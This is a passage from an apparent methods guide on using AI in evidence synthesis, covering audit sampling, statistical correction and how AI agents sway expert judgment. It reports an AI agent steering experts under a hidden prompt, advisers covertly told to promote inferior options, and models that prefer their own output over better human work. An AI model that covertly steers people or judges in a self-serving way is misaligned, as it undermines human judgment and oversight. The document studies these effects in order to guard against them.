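Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, in one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A team that checks only the judgments on which models disagree would miss these shared errors.

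Flagging disagreements for a person to check still makes more sense than taking the models' majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person who checked every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have seen the right answer for about nine in ten of the majority's mistakes. Using 15 models may produce many disagreements to check, but using only two or three will give less warning of errors.

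A person probably gives a better second opinion than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Reviewing is a different task, so the gap may not be the same.

An AI asked to check finished work can also miss errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to find them. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of unrelated text. It missed every case of swapped rows or columns, and gave page numbers as support for the wrong entries. Newer models may do better, but a team should test an AI checker with planted errors before relying on it.

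People could reasonably judge every case on which the models disagree, plus a random tenth of the cases on which they agree. Each error found in that tenth then represents about ten errors among all the unanimous answers.

### Correcting an estimate with an audit sample

An audit sample can also correct a result for errors nobody has found. Suppose an AI rates 2,000 studies and puts 30% of them at high risk of bias. Experts then rate a random sample of 200 of these studies. They move 19 into the high-risk group and 7 out of it, a net increase of 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points. The corrected rate is therefore 36%.

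Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for such a result. The method builds on a long-standing technique from survey sampling and works however the AI produced its answers. For a rate, the formula is:

standard error = √(variance of the corrections / number checked + variance of the AI's ratings / number rated)

Each correction counts as +1 if the experts moved the study up, −1 if they moved it down and 0 if they did not change its rating. The variance of the corrections is 0.126, and the variance of the AI's ratings is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The standard error is √(0.126/200 + 0.21/2,000), or 2.7 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 31% to 41%.

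The next table compares this with two simpler approaches, assuming that the AI also rated 30% of the 200 audited studies high-risk.

| Method | Studies at high risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI ratings alone | 30% | 28% to 32% |
| The 200 expert ratings alone | 36% | 29% to 43% |
| AI ratings corrected by the experts | 36% | 31% to 41% |

The AI's ratings alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value, because collecting 2,000 ratings does not remove an error they share. The experts' ratings alone give a valid but wider interval. Without the AI, the experts would have had to rate about 310 studies to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

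The gain in precision disappears if the AI is inaccurate enough. If the experts had moved 35 studies up and 23 down, the corrected rate would still be 36%, but the interval would run from 28% to 44%, wider than the one from the experts alone. The practical guide *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes newer versions of the method that protect against this loss. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that precision also depends on whether researchers keep the model's probabilities or only its most likely answer, so a team should save both.

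In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that use AI labels to look for relationships. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Highly accurate labels can still bias the results if their errors are related to what the researchers are studying. An AI that is too harsh on small trials, for example, will make small trials look worse than large ones even if they are equally good. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates software for both methods.

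The same approach works for a pooled effect in a large meta-analysis. Suppose an AI extracts results from 200 equally weighted trials, and the pooled effect is 0.30 standard deviations. Experts re-extract a random 40 of the trials and get effects that are 0.05 lower on average, so the corrected pooled effect is 0.25. If the differences between the expert and AI results have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correction has a standard error of 0.15/√40, or 0.024. The AI's average overestimate could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.10. A leave-one-out analysis would have missed this error because it is shared across trials.

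Correcting the overall rate to 36% doesn't identify which studies have the wrong rating. Of the 1,800 that nobody checked, about 171 should be rated higher and about 63 lower, but a team that wants to exclude high-risk studies can't tell which ones to re-rate. The method also needs a reasonably large audit sample, so it is of little use for a meta-analysis of ten trials.

### Why the checks need a known sampling rule

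The correction is valid only if the checked studies are representative of the unchecked ones. Suppose the experts check the 200 studies on which two models disagreed, and move 40 ratings up and 10 down, a net change of 15 percentage points. Applying that change to all 2,000 studies would raise the estimated rate from 30% to 45%. If the other 1,800 ratings were all correct, the true rate would be only 31.5%.

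The team can still check doubtful studies more often. Egami and colleagues require only that every study's chance of being checked is known and above zero. The team then divides each correction by that chance.

For example, a team could divide its 2,000 studies into 400 borderline and 1,600 clear ones and check 100 of each. Each checked borderline study then represents 4 studies, and each checked clear one represents 16. If the checks add a net 12 borderline studies and 3 clear ones to the high-risk count, the corrected count is 600 + 12 × 4 + 3 × 16 = 696, or 34.8%. Ignoring the sampling rates would give 37.5%.

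No formula can correct for AI errors on studies that had no chance of being selected for expert checking. If the experts skip every paper in a language they can't read, the audit gives no information about how well the AI rated those papers. Song and colleagues show that even an estimate based only on the experts' ratings is biased when the reason for skipping an item is related to its true answer.

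They also warn against using the same items to train a model and to correct it. In a review, this means excluding from the audit any studies the team used to adjust its prompts or write its rules. The AI will probably do unusually well on those studies, so including them would make its error rate look too low.

### When the experts disagree among themselves

The correction moves the AI's result towards the judgments of whoever checked it. Suppose Dr Osei made the changes that led to 36%, and a second expert checks the same 200 studies, raising 10 of the AI's ratings and lowering 12, which gives a corrected rate of 29%. If both experts' ratings are defensible, neither figure is wrong. The interval of 31% to 41% shows only how much Dr Osei's result might vary with a different random sample.

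The experts should first correct plain mistakes, such as an overlooked sentence about missing data. The team can then report a corrected rate for each expert, which shows readers how much the choice of expert matters. If the experts settle on a joint answer for each study, the team should still keep their original ratings.

Another option is to divide the audit sample at random among several experts, so that the result estimates what an average expert would find. The interval then has to allow for the small number of experts. If experts' corrected rates typically vary by 4 percentage points, using five experts contributes a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The combined standard error is √(2.7² + 1.8²), or 3.2 points, and the interval widens to about 30% to 42%. Giving the same five experts more studies would not reduce the 1.8 points.

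### RAISE and the joint position statement

The main guidance for teams that use AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis). More than 30 people from different organisations developed it, starting with a survey that drew 164 responses (Thomas and Hair, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*). It has three parts: recommendations for practice, advice on building and evaluating tools, and advice on choosing and using them.

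The third part sorts uses of AI into the five categories from Cochrane's March 2026 guidance. The last column below comes from *Right tool, right job* by Flemyng, who leads Cochrane's work on research integrity.

| Category | What authors may do | What they have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations | The use and a brief justification |
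| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it, usually all of it | How they checked it, and why they used the tool |
| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if tests in this review show adequate performance | How they tested it, and why they used the tool |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Rework the output extensively, or add it to established methods | How they tested it, and why they used the tool |
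| Not acceptable for use | Nothing, because the limitations are too serious | Not applicable |

*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, sorts uses of AI by how much checking they require. Grouping papers by topic to explore a field is acceptable, while drafting a protocol with a language model requires human verification. For the third category, which includes screening, data extraction and quality assessment, a team doesn't have to read every output, but it has to show that the tool works well enough on the team's own review. An audit sample is a natural way to do that.

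In November 2025, Cochrane agreed on a common position with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors responsible for their review, including any errors that come from AI. It requires human oversight and forbids AI use that compromises a review's methods. Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, from eligibility to certainty ratings, but generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar.

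Flemyng and colleagues also ask review authors to consider who will use the review and how much error they could tolerate. For rapid reviews, in which one person often screens the abstracts, they suggest adding an AI as a second reader to reduce the risk of missing studies. This is much easier to defend than replacing two human readers with AI.

Neither document sets a minimum number of checks or a maximum error rate, and Flemyng acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what is "good enough". Even accounts of Cochrane's CESAR study give different limits for the sensitivity of data extraction, with 90% and 98% in Gartlehner's plan but 92% and 97% in Flemyng. Flemyng's advice to set limits in advance is sensible, because a team that has seen the results could easily choose a limit that its tool meets.

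### Is "comparable to human performance" a sufficient test?

RAISE gives "comparable to human performance" as an example of adequate performance. That is a useful minimum for many tasks, but it isn't enough when human judgments vary.

An AI's error rate should be compared with that of the procedure it will replace, which in a Cochrane review means two people. An AI that misses 10% of relevant studies performs about as well as one volunteer in Gartlehner's screening trial, but much worse than a pair.

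Small tests can also make unequal performance look comparable. Suppose an AI finds 45 of 50 eligible studies and the human team finds 46 of 50. If these results came from separate samples, the AI's sensitivity could be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than the team's to 9 points higher.

It is better to compare AI–expert agreement with agreement between experts, because experts also differ from each other. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) made this comparison for research on microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with the experts' about as much as the experts' overlapped with each other. However, an average agreement score can hide a model's tendency to rate consistently higher or lower than experts. In this study, two Gemini models tended to rate the strength of evidence slightly higher than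 the experts did, and GPT-5 tended to rate it slightly lower.

That tendency to err in one direction can matter more than the number of errors. For example, an AI and a human team might each get ten trials wrong by 5 mmHg in a meta-analysis of 100 equally weighted trials. If the team's errors are equally likely to go in either direction, they will typically move the pooled estimate by about 0.16 mmHg. If the AI's errors all exaggerate the benefit, they will move it by 0.5 mmHg, about three times as far.

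A stronger test would therefore check whether the AI's errors lean in one direction and whether its pooled estimate and conclusion fall within the range that competent experts would reach. A large enough audit sample can show the first, and the simulation or weighted multiverse can show the second. People should investigate a failure before rejecting the result, because the AI may have found trials that every human team overlooked.

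### What an AI-executed review should record

Flemyng and colleagues already ask authors to report the tool, its version and the dates of use, along with its purpose, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any interests the authors have in it. Other people will need more than that to judge an AI-executed review:

- the full prompts and settings, the number of runs, and how many records the AI received at a time, since this affected the results in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*
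- every rule for eligibility, extraction and rating, with the date the team settled it and the defensible alternatives it turned down
- each AI judgment, the passage behind it, and any other eligible numbers in the same trial report
- how the team chose its audit sample, with each item's chance of selection
- each expert's own ratings before discussion, including the direction of every change to the AI's answer
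- full counts of right and wrong decisions to keep or reject, as Madeyski and colleagues recommend, instead of a single accuracy score
- the pooled estimate and conclusion before and after correction, and under the defensible alternatives that matter most

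## Keeping the human check independent of the AI

Audit corrections and estimates of the experts' range are useful only if the experts reach their own answers. The quickest check is to read the AI's answer and decide whether it seems reasonable, which can catch a mistake such as swapped treatment groups. But on a judgment call, the AI's answer will usually seem reasonable even to an expert who would have chosen differently, so the expert approves it and nobody records the disagreement.

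### A trial in which a coin flip set the AI's opinion

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured how strongly an AI agent's opinion affects experts' judgment calls. The trial comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind the test, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

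The 50 participants all practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of programmes or treatments. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

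*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each participant faced, with the options for each. The first four resemble the judgment calls reviewers make about outcomes, eligibility, weights and statistical models.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time in the two groups of farms |
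| Farms covered | All members, or only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service, or end it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article about the trial, reports that a hidden prompt told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent's opinions were assigned.

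| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Analytical decisions that matched the agent's side | 86%, where chance is 50% |
| Effect of the agent's side on the analytical decisions | 72 percentage points (P < 0.001) |
| Effect of the agent's side on the final recommendation | 17 points (P = 0.069) |
| Effect of the agent's disagreement on switching sides | 53 points (P < 0.001) |
| Participants who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
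| Participants who mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% |

The first two rows describe the same result. If 86% of people choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other option, the difference is 72 percentage points.

The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. Each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial had a quarter as much data on recommendations as on the four analytical decisions. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the analytical decisions affect the estimate, which affects whether the service seems worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is less certain than the 86%, because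 it comes from only 50 recommendations and an analysis that the researchers had not registered.

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants could usually recall afterwards what they had decided, and that a slight majority felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But when participants explained their decisions, most repeated the agent's reasons without mentioning the agent. A review team therefore can't find out how much an AI influenced its experts by asking them afterwards.

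IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The group without AI seems to have been small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the agent probably reduced mistakes, and removing it would bring many of them back, but it also reduced how much experts' own opinions shaped the judgment calls.

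### Persuasion, or going along

The trial doesn't distinguish experts whom the agent persuaded from experts who had no strong view and went along with it. Both probably occurred. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the expert had taken one, and on 39% the expert neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But experts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% when it agreed, so the agent also influenced experts who already had a view.

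The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. An expert persuaded by the agent may need to hear the case for the other option, while one who went along may need more time or a reason to think about the question at all. The distinction doesn't matter for estimating how experts would have divided on their own, because the agent changed the answer in both cases.

Fifty people is a small sample, but the main result is too large for that to matter much. Even if each person's four decisions provided no more information than one, the 95% interval around 86% would be about 76% to 96%. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This is a weakness, but a 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on small changes to the plan.

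The trial's setting is a better reason for caution. The agent had instructions to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An AI that only fills in a data extraction form may have less influence. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. Clinicians reviewing trials in their own field might hold firmer opinions, but in this trial neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

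Both options were defensible on every decision, so the 86% doesn't show that experts would accept wrong answers as readily. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested worse options in an experiment where 233 participants consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that preferences shifted towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, and that most participants still found these advisers helpful.

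### How deference hides disagreement

In a simple model of how this could affect a review, experts adopt whatever the AI proposes on 72% of judgment calls and decide for themselves on the other 28%. If the AI's proposal is chosen at random from two equally popular options, experts would agree with it 86% of the time (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5), as in the trial.

In the walking review, the AI made the same choices as the published version. Of the expert panel, 40% preferred the strictest age rule. Under the model, only 11% (0.28 × 40%) would have chosen that rule if the panel had seen the AI's answer first. The table repeats the weighted multiverse with all four judgment calls adjusted in this way.

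| | Experts judge alone | Experts see the AI's answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the strictest age rule | 40% | 11% |
| Find a significant benefit | 41% | 79% |
| Average reduction | 2.6 mmHg | 2.9 mmHg |
| Standard deviation between experts | 0.6 mmHg | 0.3 mmHg |

Four in five experts now appear to support a result that most of them would not have reached on their own. The average has moved towards the AI's 3.0 mmHg, and the spread between experts has halved. If the AI's influence were only half as strong as in the trial, 58% of the experts would still find a significant benefit.

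The same problem affects audit samples. In the audit of risk-of-bias ratings, the experts changed 26 ratings, which raised the estimated share of high-risk studies from 30% to 36%. If those experts had seen the AI's ratings and deferred to them at the trial's rate, they would have changed about seven, and the corrected share would be about 32%. The interval, 28% to 35%, would be narrower than before and would exclude the 36% estimated from the experts' independent ratings.

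Published reviews will also become a less reliable guide to how experts differ. In a separate test, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many review teams use the same model, that may be why their methods sections agree. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. Organizers of many-analysts projects should therefore record which teams used AI, and for which decisions.

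### Automation bias in reviews

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour information from an automated system, even when it is less accurate than a human expert. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, argues that it could affect data extraction at several points. Even if the AI only highlights relevant passages, a reviewer may neglect the rest of the article. A reviewer who checks numbers the AI has extracted is one step further from the source. Reviewers may also believe they have considered everything when the AI has read the main article but not its supplements or registration.

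Macnamara presents no data on how often this happens, but proposes an experiment to find out. It would randomly assign skilled reviewers to work without AI or with an AI acting as an assistant, an independent second extractor or a judge. Macnamara expects reviewers to defer more to a judge or second extractor than to an assistant, because those roles imply more authority. The commentary also cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm. If that applies to reviews, making authors responsible for AI errors, as Cochrane does, will not be enough to keep their checks independent.

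Research on other tasks shows why human checks can fail. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several people reviewing the work of AI agents accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers observed 20 professionals doing a data science assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less.

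That last result may seem to conflict with the Anthropic trial, where expertise gave no reliable protection. One explanation is that the assessment could contain invalid work, which an expert can recognise. When both options are valid, an expert has no flaw to find, so careful checking leaves the AI's choice in place.

Reviewers can also lose independence before the AI gives its final answers. Macnamara points out that a reviewer who keeps rewording prompts until the output looks right may be training the AI to agree with them. The reviewer's own definitions may shift as well. Agreement between the two is then little better evidence than the reviewer's opinion alone. If the reviewer's answers will serve as the check, someone else should therefore write or test the prompts.

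### Using another AI as the checker

An AI checker doesn't get tired, but it may not be independent either. Models share errors, and having them review each other's work doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. They may also be biased when judging human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

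This is a serious problem for a review in which an AI settles disagreements between a person and another AI. Suppose the two disagree on 20 extracted numbers and the person is right on 12. A judge that always picks the AI's version would replace 12 correct numbers with wrong ones. Hiding who gave each answer is an obvious precaution, but a model might still favour an explanation written in its own style.

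AI checkers can also be influenced by what they see first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from an earlier check could change an AI judge's decision even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier information doesn't fully solve the problem, because reducing the influence of earlier verdicts can also remove helpful corrections.

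Models differ greatly in how readily they change an answer when challenged. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) challenged AI agents' estimates in an auditing task. Under the basic challenge, GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate, while Claude Opus 5.5 changed its estimate in 11% of cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 72% and Gemma 4 31B in 97%. A team can run a similar test by giving its checker some correct answers falsely labelled as rejected by an earlier reviewer, and some wrong answers labelled as approved.

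### Comparing the remedies

The remedies protect different things, and the evidence for them varies.

| Remedy | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The expert's own first answer | Indirect, from experiments in which people changed their initial views |
| Showing both options with reasons | Awareness of the alternatives | Direct test of showing alternative analyses, with 48 novice analysts |
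| Using agents with opposing leans | A strong case for each option | Indirect, from agents whose assigned beliefs led to different results |
| Adding a blind second reviewer | A separate human judgment | Tests of pairs of people, without an AI as the first reviewer |
| Recording who proposed each choice | Evidence of the AI's influence | Indirect, from participants who left the agent out of their accounts |

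Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested the second remedy in *Agentic Path Maps*. Participants stated what they believed about a research question, such as whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights, then saw AI-generated analyses of real data and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result available. For another they saw three or nine analyses, with the choices behind each.

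The researchers scored how far people moved towards an extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who first guessed 0, saw a result of 10 and settled on 6 would score 0.6. Showing people several analyses lowered the average score by 0.28, but they took about 138 seconds longer and needed more mental effort. Going from three analyses to nine seemed to help less than going from one to several. A review team could therefore start by showing experts the AI's choice and two alternatives, with the pooled estimate for each.

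Seeing alternatives moved participants towards the middle of the results but barely widened the range of answers they considered plausible. The researchers also made the single analysis as misleading as they could, so the benefit of seeing alternatives may be smaller when the AI's result is more typical. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative variable or model. This suggests that asking experts to think of another approach won't replace a prepared list.

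**Judging first** lets the team keep the experts' first answers, though people may still change their minds. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had all recorded a belief before they saw any results, and many in the Anthropic trial gave up a side they had already taken. The team should use first answers to estimate the experts' range and to correct the AI's results. It can use later answers in the review itself, because the AI may have pointed out something the expert missed.

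A blind second reviewer provides the same protection but takes more work. The extra work may not be worthwhile for catching plain mistakes, because double extraction gained little over simple checking in the trials cited by Zhu and colleagues. It is easier to justify for judgment calls, because a checker who sees a defensible answer has no reason to change it. Macnamara also warns against bringing in a second extractor only when the first disagrees with the AI, since someone who sees only a few odd cases gets little practice with the literature. The second reviewer should therefore extract some complete trials as well.

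Two agents that lean in opposite directions could each make the best case for one option. Miao's and Bertran's experiments showed that such agents reach different results, but experts might simply follow the more fluent one. The arguments should be of similar length and appear in random order. A team that doesn't want to run two agents can ask one to make the best case for each side, or follow Turner's suggestion and give the agent a standing instruction to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

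Recording who proposed each choice shows which human answers a team can count as evidence, though it won't make anyone more independent. The record should come from the saved session, since people leave the agent out when they recall what happened. Software can help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes Sidecar, a prototype that displays choices an agent has made without instructions from the user, such as which formula to use.

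For the few judgment calls that could change the conclusion, a team can combine most of these remedies:

1. **Ask blind.** Give each expert the full trial report and the written rule, but not the AI's answer or the passages it highlighted. Save the expert's answer and any other answer the expert would defend.
2. **Show the alternatives.** Reveal the AI's answer together with the best case for each option.
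3. **Ask again.** Save the second answer separately, with the reason for any change. Correct the first answer only if the expert can point to a passage they had overlooked.

The walking review would need 20 blind answers, one from each of five experts on each of four judgment calls. In a large audit, the team can also hide the AI's answer on a random half of the items to measure how much the AI influences the experts. If the experts agree with the AI on 35 of 50 items when its answer is hidden and 45 of 50 when it is visible, seeing the answer raises agreement by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 35. The correction should then use only the items where the answer was hidden.
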